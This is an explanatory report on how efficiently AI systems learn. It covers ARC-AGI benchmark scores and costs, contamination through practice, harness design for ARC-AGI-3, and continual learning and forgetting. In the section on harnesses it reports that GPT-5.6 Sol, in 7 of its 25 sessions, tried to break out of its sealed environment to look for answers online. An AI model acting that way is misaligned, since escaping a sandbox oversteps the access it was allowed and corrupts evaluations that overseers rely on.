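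The cost of scoring near 90% on ARC-AGI-1 fell almost 400-fold in a year. The last figure in the table comes from the competition's compute limit, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives as $50 for 120 puzzles. ARC Prize put the cost of its human testers at about $17 per puzzle, including attendance fees.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that better engineering would be enough to reach the target score, but that matching human efficiency would take new scientific ideas. By December, Chen's system had passed the target at a lower cost than the human testers. Efficiency improved much faster than they expected, at least when measured by cost.

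Cost is an indirect measure of learning, though, because prices can fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. They can also fall when a developer trains the model more beforehand, since a model that has practised on millions of puzzles may recognise a rule it would otherwise have to work out. Chen's low cost rules out an enormous search during the test, but the table excludes training costs, so it doesn't show how much practice the system needed beforehand.

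The amount of reasoning also varies more than the puzzles' difficulty would suggest. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

### Do the scores overstate learning?

The foundation believes that practice has inflated scores on both benchmarks. Part of its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green, without being given it. This shows that the model had learned the format, but public descriptions of ARC include the code, so its use isn't evidence that the model had seen the hidden answers.

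Mass-produced practice is a more serious concern. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a way to do it without any leak: a model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. A developer can repeat this for millions of puzzles, enough for most hidden puzzles to resemble one of them. The foundation thinks something like this has happened with frontier models, though it can't tell whether it was deliberate. Chollet and colleagues add that they can't measure how much it has helped.

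The results on the private puzzles address only part of this criticism. Chen's system ran offline on puzzles that no company had seen, so leaked answers can't explain its score. But the private puzzles are similar in style to the public ones, so dense practice would help with them too. NVARC openly relied on such practice in 2025.

After this kind of practice, a system still has to generalise to some extent, because each hidden puzzle has its own rule and the system has only a few examples from which to find it. A person who spent months on similar puzzles would also learn something and improve, but their score would no longer show how well they cope with something unfamiliar. In Chollet's terms, the practice increases the system's priors and leaves less for it to generalise.

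A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule, which a score that counts only correct grids does not detect. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested for this in 2025 on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format. They asked o3 and other models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. Given the grids as text, the best models were about as accurate as people but stated the intended rule less often. Some of their rules relied on surface features such as the numbers that stand for colours, which a person looking at a coloured grid never sees.

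### Is reasoning tied to knowledge?

Chollet and colleagues claim more broadly that reasoning models can reliably learn a type of task if pretraining covered the subject well and a program can check the answers. They say the models remain weak elsewhere, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. If they are right, high ARC scores are evidence that developers have now covered ARC, but little evidence of how a model would learn something else.

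The claim about models fits the evidence from unfamiliar programming languages, where a model did far better once it could turn the problem into Python. The claim about people is too strong. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a logic puzzle that involved choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. None of the 40 students solved it when the rule was about letters and numbers, but 29 did when it was about the legal drinking age, although the logic was the same. People's reasoning also depends on what they know, so the difference from models is one of degree.

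Knowledge alone can't explain the models' improvement either. In March 2026, models trained on most of the internet, presumably including a great deal about ARC, still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 unless they reasoned at length. The Decoder described both benchmarks as saturated that month, but also concluded that reaching that point had taken real advances in AI. Models seem to have become better at working out rules and also to have been trained on the kinds of rules that ARC uses. We can't tell from the scores how much each contributed, which is one reason the foundation moved on to interactive games.

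### Small networks trained from scratch

Other researchers have studied how much a network can learn from the puzzles without pretraining on text. Their networks are far smaller than frontier language models and start from random weights.

The most extreme example is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, which trains a new network on each puzzle. The network must reproduce the puzzle's grids, and training penalises it for the amount of information it uses. Storing every square separately would use more information, so the network does better if it finds a pattern that covers all the examples. It then fills in the missing output to fit that pattern. This is a practical version of looking for the shortest program. The developers designed the network to treat rotated or recoloured grids alike. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

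Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) repeatedly applies one small network with 7 million parameters. It starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The repetition lets the network carry out calculations too long for a single pass.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Keya Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats each puzzle as turning one picture into another. A language model normally receives a grid as a long string of numbers, so two squares that touch vertically can be 30 tokens apart. Hu and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, a standard network for processing images, and placed each grid on a larger canvas at different sizes and positions. These visual features roughly doubled the network's score, and a combination of several networks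 reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the average person's 64% on the same public puzzles. This suggests that some of language models' early failures came from how they received the grids, not from an inability to learn the rules.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes an ordinary small transformer that he trained for 67 cents in an hour and a half on one graphics card. He gave the network a different set of adjustable numbers for each puzzle so that it could learn what the puzzles had in common while keeping their rules separate.

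| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | small | 44% | 7% |
| Hu and colleagues' vision network | 18 million | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| 2026 competition entry | 76 million | – | 35.69% |

Faisal reports the last result, which comes from the competition's public leaderboard and was scored on puzzles that are not public. The other networks' scores are mostly on public puzzles.

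These networks learn from very little data in total. Vakde's training set has about 1,000 puzzles, which would contain 7.2 million squares if each had four pairs of full-size grids. By comparison, a frontier model's training text has trillions of tokens, and an adult has encountered 200 million tokens of language, not counting visual experience. Learning simple grid rules evidently doesn't require internet-scale data.

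Training repeats this small number of puzzles many times. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the method for TRM and similar networks usually makes 1,000 rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each puzzle. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) raised the scores to 50.0% and 8.3% by training for 100,000 epochs, or passes over the puzzles. According to *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), Hu and colleagues also used hundreds of thousands of extra examples, which greatly improved the results. A researcher had written programs to generate these new examples of the public training rules.

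Most of these networks also train on the example pairs of the puzzles they will be tested on. This is allowed, since a person sees those examples too, but it means the network needs more training for each new puzzle. In August 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation examined TRM's larger predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The model scored 41% after training on all the available puzzles and 31% after training only on the example pairs of the test puzzles. About three-quarters of its score therefore came from fitting the test puzzles' own examples rather than from experience with other puzzles.

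That may be why the small networks' scores fell so far on ARC-AGI-2, where a solver has to combine several familiar ideas in a new way. NVARC, which started from a pretrained language model, scored about three times as high in 2025. Pretraining seemed to supply concepts that a few hundred puzzles could not. But a year later the 76-million-parameter network beat NVARC's score without any pretraining on text, which weakens that conclusion. If a language model wrote the practice puzzles, though, part of the network's skill comes from that model's pretraining, as with the small models trained on TinyStories.

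## Learning an unknown game by playing it: ARC-AGI-3

An ARC grid puzzle comes with examples, and the solver only has to find the rule behind them. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead consists of small games with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to learn the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes. The foundation compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed the first time they played. Each action is a unit of marginal data, so the score compares how much new experience models and people need to learn the same unfamiliar game.

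### The games

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A game accepts at most five keys, an undo key and clicks on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. People see the grid as a picture, while models usually receive it as text.

In an invented example game, the first screen shows a small blue square, a grey wall with a gap in it, and a red patch on the far side. The player tries a few keys, finds that they move the square, and takes it through the gap to the red patch, which ends the level. In level 2, the gap is closed and opens only when the player clicks on a yellow cell. In level 3, the opened gap closes again after four moves. A player who understood the first two levels needs only a few actions to notice the new rule, but one who got through them by luck still has to learn all the rules.

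The real games have at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The first level is deliberately easy. In one game, random moves win it once in 355 attempts. To rule out winning the later levels by luck, the ARC Prize Foundation ran programs that made up to a million random moves and required that they beat none of those levels.

A program can complete some levels by trying actions more or less blindly. Tufa Labs won a preview competition in 2025 with StochasticGoose, a four-layer network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The score depends on the number of actions because the foundation wanted to reward players who form a theory of the game and act on it.

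The finished benchmark has 135 games. The foundation published 25 of them and kept 55 for the semi-private set and 55 for the fully private one.

### The human baseline

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tested each game. During 90-minute sessions, testers played each game once, with a limit of 30 minutes per game. The typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation paid testers $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they finished. It discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through games and abandoned the hard ones.

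A game qualified if at least two people completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore reflects how the foundation chose them, as with ARC-AGI-2. A game could qualify even if eight of its ten testers failed, although many games were finished by at least six people.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When the number of finishers is even, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts. Because only finishers count, the baseline for a hard final level may rest on two or three testers, who were probably better than average at the game.

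The baseline includes actions that players spent finding out how the game works. The foundation also estimated the fewest actions that someone who already understood each game would need. Subtracting this estimate from the number of actions in the best first attempt gives roughly how many actions the best players spent on learning.

### From actions to a score

The foundation's measure, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), starts with a score for each level:

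Level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and (human baseline / model's actions)]²

An unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game is an average in which later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 has a weight of 2, and so on:

Game score = sum of (weight × level score) / sum of weights

The benchmark score is the average over all games. Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. A model completes two levels in 10 actions each and two more in 20 each, but fails the last.

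| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 4.75 out of 15, or about 32%, although the model finished four of the five levels. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half credit would be too generous for a player who needs twice as many actions. RHAE therefore understates a slow learner's sample efficiency. A level score of 25% means the model was half as efficient as the baseline, and 1% means it was a tenth as efficient.

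The squaring also makes a person's score look low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score, though many testers presumably lost points by not finishing. OpenAI has an interest in a low human average, but we should expect an average well below 100% when the baseline comes only from people who succeeded.

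The rule for models that beat the baseline is less clear. The foundation's written explanation caps a level's score at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. Extra credit on some levels can make up for slow play on others, but not for an unfinished level, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model can therefore get a perfect score without being as efficient as people on every level. For example, if it earned the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it could use 68% more actions than people on the last level and still score 100% under the formula, or 20% more under the written explanation.

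To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It considers the effect negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn only 4%. But the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to do better on levels 3 to 6. This could matter for a model that explores a lot at first and then plays well.

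### Scores from March to December 2026

Frontier models could hardly play the games when the benchmark came out. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that completed only the first level of every six-level game, at human speed, would have scored almost ten times as much. The next releases scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 raised the record to 1.5%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8%. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

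In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers between moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward notes that the model selects. The "provider adapter" uses features of OpenAI's programming interface that preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

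Astra also used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. A model that did this well across all levels would score far more than 62.7%, so the 96% figure must either come from the adapter runs or leave out levels that the model never finished. So on these games, a frontier model that retains its earlier reasoning needs no more experience to learn than people do.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
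|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Reports of Claude Fable 5.2's score differ by almost 20 points. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72%, whereas Faisal gives 81.2% and Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79%. Most of the difference is probably due to the harness. *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness, but its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match Faisal's adapter scores, so Fable's 97.72% is probably an adapter score too. The other two scores are both for the standard harness and might come from different settings.

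Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapters, so which model comes first depends on the harness. The foundation runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two near the top are weak evidence that one model learns faster than another.

Further down the list, scores on static puzzles are a poor guide to scores on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 81.7% and 83.9%, but they scored 2.55% and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness could again explain some of that difference, but it is so large that exploring a game probably requires abilities that the grid puzzles don't test.

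### What the harness changes

Sol's 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's engineers, since the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. They found two causes in the harness the foundation used in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see about 40 screens at most.

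OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and using "compaction", which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the semi-private set of games, where Sol had scored lower than on the public one.

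A summary leaves things out, so some researchers keep a full record outside the conversation and let the model search it. Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University had a model write short Python programs to look things up in its own history, for example to find every time a certain key had no effect. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score on one version of a public game rose from 0 to 97.1%, which shows that the model could read the grids well enough. Trouble reading them had been one possible explanation for the low scores. On another game it scored 0 with and without the harness, which shows that a good memory doesn't help if the model never works out what to do.

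Retrieving only the relevant parts of the history can also save money. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites a finding that this approach used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores.

Other harnesses have the model turn the game itself into a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, call theirs Schema. In the invented game, it would work roughly like this:

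1. The model decides which cells belong together as objects, such as the blue square, the wall and the red patch.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. It checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far and corrects any rule that fails.
4. It searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches the red patch.
5. It plays those moves in the real game, and goes back to the rules if something unexpected happens.

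The model can try thousands of moves in its own program, and none of them count as actions. Schema scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 99% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both scores are somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. But Sol scored 13.3% on the same games with the standard harness, and a few replays can't account for a rise of more than 80 points.

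Newer models need less prompting to work this way. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 an ordinary coding environment, a command for taking actions and a log of what had happened, with no advice about ARC. Opus 5 finished 24 of the 25 public games and scored 96.2%, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). It wrote 269 programs, including code to interpret the screen in every game and a working simulator in nine. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in a similar set-up and took about three times as many actions. In 7 of its 25 sessions, it also tried to break out of its sealed environment to look for answers online.

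Tools alone were not enough for earlier models. In May the foundation used the agent software OpenClaw to give a model memory and the ability to run code. The model, which Karten's *Continual Harness* identifies as Opus 4.7, scored 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. The comparison with Berman's result is rough because the harnesses differ, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from the models. Tufa Labs came to a similar view while building a competition entry around a model with 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs found hand-made tools hurt performance, and that its gains came from image input and better base models.

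We can't always tell which feature of a harness raises the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning was turned off. That is 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. A run without reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve, so preserving it may not be the main explanation for Astra's score, although that explanation fitted Sol well in July.

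### Memory or outside help?

At launch, the foundation said it would test models without tools or a harness. It would tell each model only that it was playing a game and should try to win, and would carry the model's reply over to the next turn. It argued that a system with human-level general intelligence wouldn't need someone to build special equipment for each new task. It had also seen how easily people can put their own intelligence into a harness. To demonstrate this, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

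The rules then loosened in stages. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation rewrote the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, inviting the model to pass notes to itself. After OpenAI's experiment in July, Chollet said that harnesses made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings available to any customer were acceptable if the company reported them along with the cost. Since Astra, the foundation has published results for both harnesses. It still doesn't let models run code or search the web in official tests unless it says so.

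Keeping a model's reasoning seems much closer to ordinary memory than to outside help, since the human testers could remember why they had pressed each key. Compaction is roughly similar to how people remember the gist of a game rather than every screen. The adapter score is therefore the fairer of the two for a comparison with people. TNW objects that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also notes that any developer can use the same features, so customers can use the assembled system too.

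The standard harness helps in comparing companies because every model gets the same one, but the models may still run through interfaces with different features. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked memory features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came from better memory rather than faster learning.

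It is harder to say whether code counts as outside help. The human testers had no computer to simulate the game on, so a model that writes a simulator has an aid they lacked. But the model writes the simulator itself, from its own observations, and a person builds something like it in their head. Schema gives the model more outside help than Berman's set-up does, because its developers told the model how to investigate a game, and that advice is a prior in Chollet's terms.

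High scores on the public games need particular caution. Those games have been online since March, so a model released in July could have been trained on them. ARC Prize also contradicts itself about their difficulty. It described the public set as easier than the private sets in its launch paper, but describes it as harder than the semi-private set in its current testing policy. Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8% are consistent with the launch paper, though one model is weak evidence.

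### What an action count leaves out

Because reasoning between moves doesn't count, a model with a simulator can practise at length before each real action. Byrnes objected to leaving AlphaZero's imagined games out of its experience, and the same objection applies here. Astra did something similar without running code. The foundation found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves.

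The price of a run gives a rough idea of how much computation it used. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. A human tester cost the foundation roughly $13 to $21 a game, including the attendance fee and the bonus. Berman's run with Opus 5 came close to that, at $540 for 25 public games, or about $22 a game.

More reasoning effort can lower the total cost. On the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. By thinking harder about each move, it finished in fewer moves and used fewer tokens in total. It therefore needed less data and less computation, although reducing one often means increasing the other.

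The score also doesn't count anything before the first move, including a model's pretraining and the lifetime of experience that helps people with even simple games.

A more specific worry is that a company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, as it could with the grid puzzles. The foundation can't rule this out because it can't inspect a closed model's training data.

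There are some signs of targeted practice. Anthropic did not explain how Opus 5 scored 20 times as much as Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers specially labelled data and reinforcement learning plausible causes, and adds that independent tests suggest narrower gains elsewhere. Astra's record looks similar. It scored eight times as much as Sol on the standard harness but, according to TNW, no better than the model it replaced on a broad index of abilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

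However, Astra also beat the median person at the obscure card game in Epoch AI's test, which has little in common with ARC's coloured grids. The semi-private games have different rules from the public ones, so practice could help mainly by teaching a model how to explore: to test one key at a time, notice what changed and suspect that a new object does something. People learn those habits from years of toys, puzzles and video games, and we don't usually disqualify them for it. The practice would still count towards a model's total data, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it there was.

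The competition's winners have to publish their solutions, so more is known about what went into their systems. Their entries run offline on games that no company has seen. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, well below the scores of the leading commercial models with their adapters. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 has not been claimed.

### The foundation's reading and ARC-AGI-4

With the adapter, Astra met the foundation's standard for beating ARC-AGI-3 on the semi-private games. OpenAI presented the result as the start of the AGI era, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for that was still lacking. This fits the foundation's definition of AGI, which covers far more than small games on a grid.

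By December the foundation was more specific about what models could do. It said that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, and cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude as one example. In its view, such work draws on the same abilities as the games: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring.

The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The foundation could measure human efficiency in ARC-AGI-3 by counting actions because at least two of ten ordinary people could finish each game in half an hour. If few people can produce the new idea that an ARC-AGI-4 task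 requires, the foundation will need another way to measure human efficiency.

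## Keeping a skill after learning it

With OpenAI's adapter, GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few actions as people did. If a human tester played one of those games again a week later, they would probably remember some of the rules and do better. Playing would not have changed Astra's weights, so it would have to work the game out again unless its harness had saved information from the first time. Continual learning means improving over a long series of tasks without losing what was learned from earlier ones.

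*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, describes continual learning with one rule:

(new weights, new stored state) = update(old weights, old stored state, experience)

A learner can keep a skill by changing its weights, its stored state or both. The stored state is whatever the harness keeps outside the weights, such as a record of earlier sessions or a file of notes.

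### Records, notes and retrieval

The simplest method is to leave the full record of earlier sessions in the prompt. The model can use an event after seeing it once, but the record takes more computation to process as it grows and eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can take in. The model can instead write shorter notes on what it has learned and read them next time. One event can again be enough if the model draws the right lesson from it. With retrieval, the harness stores many short entries and searches for those that seem relevant. The store can become very large, but an entry only helps if the search finds it.

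*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on six kinds of work. In one, a model answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Using fewer trial queries earns more points, so remembering these quirks helps the model score higher. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

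The researchers also ran each system with its memory wiped before every question, and calculated how much of the possible improvement its memory provided:

Gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%.

| What the system kept | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
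|---|---|---|
| Full record | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| The model's own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Retrieval of the ten most relevant entries | – | 20.2% |
| A playbook revised after each problem | – | 8.6% |
| A coding harness that summarises old messages | 23.9% | 14.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that the plain record beats systems built to manage memory. Their results support this for notes and playbooks, but retrieval did just as well as the plain record with GPT-5.4. However, Sonnet with notes carried over the most knowledge when the environment changed, while GPT-5.4 with the full record carried over almost none. Models often failed because they reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite feedback.

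Even the best system missed three-quarters of the possible gain. Nobody knows how much of that gain is achievable, because the study had no human participants and the best way to learn many of the tasks is unknown.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Storing a fact in the weights usually takes many more examples. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital. The models scored 26% to 33% on multiple-choice questions about facts that had appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and 79% to 89% on facts that had appeared more often.

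There was no exact number of exposures at which a model went from not knowing a fact to knowing it. Christoph and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the chance of a correct answer after n sentences:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + n)^α

A higher α means the model learns more from each sentence. The most efficient model had an α of 0.120, which gives it an even chance of getting a fact right after about 110 sentences. The least efficient had an α of 0.084 and would need about 840. These figures are rough, partly because the curve underestimates accuracy on the most common facts, and partly because a sentence can mention a company and its founder without stating who founded the company.

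The models had at most 432 million parameters, and the larger ones did better on rare facts, so a frontier model probably needs fewer exposures. Frequency still matters in bigger training runs. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined the open model OLMo after 1.7 trillion training tokens and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the model's chance of recalling it. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

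*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that the number of times a child hears a word before learning it falls exponentially with age. Christoph and colleagues saw no such acceleration in their models. Accuracy on facts seen a given number of times levelled off early in training and barely changed over billions of further tokens. However, Marosi and Antal's chess models learned a missing skill much faster after more training, so the contrast between children and models may apply more to isolated facts than to skills that build on one another.

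### The same material in a prompt and in training

A model may not be able to use a fact stored in its weights as flexibly as a fact in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented material through finetuning and in its prompt. One set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a certain film. The model then had to name the person from the description.

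The model scored almost perfectly with all the descriptions in its prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model always favored names that had come at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the question.

The difference was smaller when the material was a connected body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, disguised with nonsense words. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of these facts, probably because related statements gave it another way to reach the answer. Both methods did poorly on categories with only one stated fact.

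Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They put the training material in a model's prompt, had the model write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from it, and added these to the training text. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than in-context learning. This required no new outside information, but it took more computation before training. The method is similar to working through the implications of a chapter, as a student might, instead of rereading it.

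### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on something new can also erase skills a model has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and it quickly stopped getting the first set of sums right. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so if the new training examples don't include the old sums, nothing stops the old answers from getting worse.

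In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model questions that required using the facts, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

After training repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, the model answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. After training on 24 varied examples of each fact, including questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The original model answered 91% correctly when given the relevant fact in its prompt, though its answers were marked more leniently.

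How well the model remembered a fact depended most on how the researchers taught the later ones. In another test, they taught one fact and then ten more. The model answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact when they taught the other ten with varied examples, compared with 8% to 9% when they used repeated statements. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. Varied examples seem to make a new fact easier to use and do less damage to what is already in the weights.

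Some of the forgotten knowledge remained. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, it still gave the original statement a higher probability than before training, typically keeping 69% of the initial increase. Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training. O'Neill and colleagues didn't do this, so their results show how much a model forgets when it trains only on new examples.

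Forgetting also slows with time. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that a model's memory of a fact fades with the logarithm of further training, so the model loses about as much between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 2,000 and 4,000. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar pattern for false facts. After seeing each fact as few as ten times, the model forgot quickly at first but then kept part of it. The facts that lasted longest were neither completely ordinary nor completely random.

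### Weights that change while the model runs

Some experimental networks update some of their weights as they process text. In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues replaced a network's working memory with a small model inside the larger one. Each new stretch of text trains the small model a little, so its weights store a compressed version of the text so far. The network processes the text only once, but the small model has a fixed size, so it can't keep every detail.

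These weights usually return to their starting values when the text ends, as they do in test-time training on ARC puzzles, so the network keeps nothing for the next session. A developer could save the changes instead, but would then have to prevent later updates from overwriting them.

It isn't yet clear how such networks compare with notes over a long series of tasks. Asawa and colleagues did not test any, and *Continual Learning Exam* kept every model's weights fixed.

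### How people keep and lose skills

People also forget a lot. In the 1880s, Ebbinghaus found that relearning a list of syllables after a day took about two-thirds as long as learning it the first time. After a month it took almost 80% as long. He forgot most of the list within a day and much less in the weeks that followed. Language models also forget quickly at first and then more slowly. The time he saved when relearning shows that he retained something of lists he could no longer recite.

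Meaningful knowledge can last much longer. In 1984 Harry Bahrick tested Americans who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. They had forgotten a lot in the first few years, but still remembered much of the rest decades later.

The timing of practice makes a large difference to how much people remember. Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues found in 2008 that people who needed to remember facts for a week did best if they reviewed them after a day. For a test almost a year later, the best gap was about three weeks.

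Sleep seems to help as well. In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes them with older memories. That mixing would protect the brain from catastrophic forgetting. In a 2002 experiment by Matthew Walker and colleagues, people tapped a newly learned sequence of keys about 20% faster after a night's sleep, with no further practice. Other researchers have since argued that part of this gain was recovery from tiredness.

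### Improvement over a series of games

People improved faster than models over repeated games in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Eight people played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, and all eight finished with a higher average score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the three models tested.

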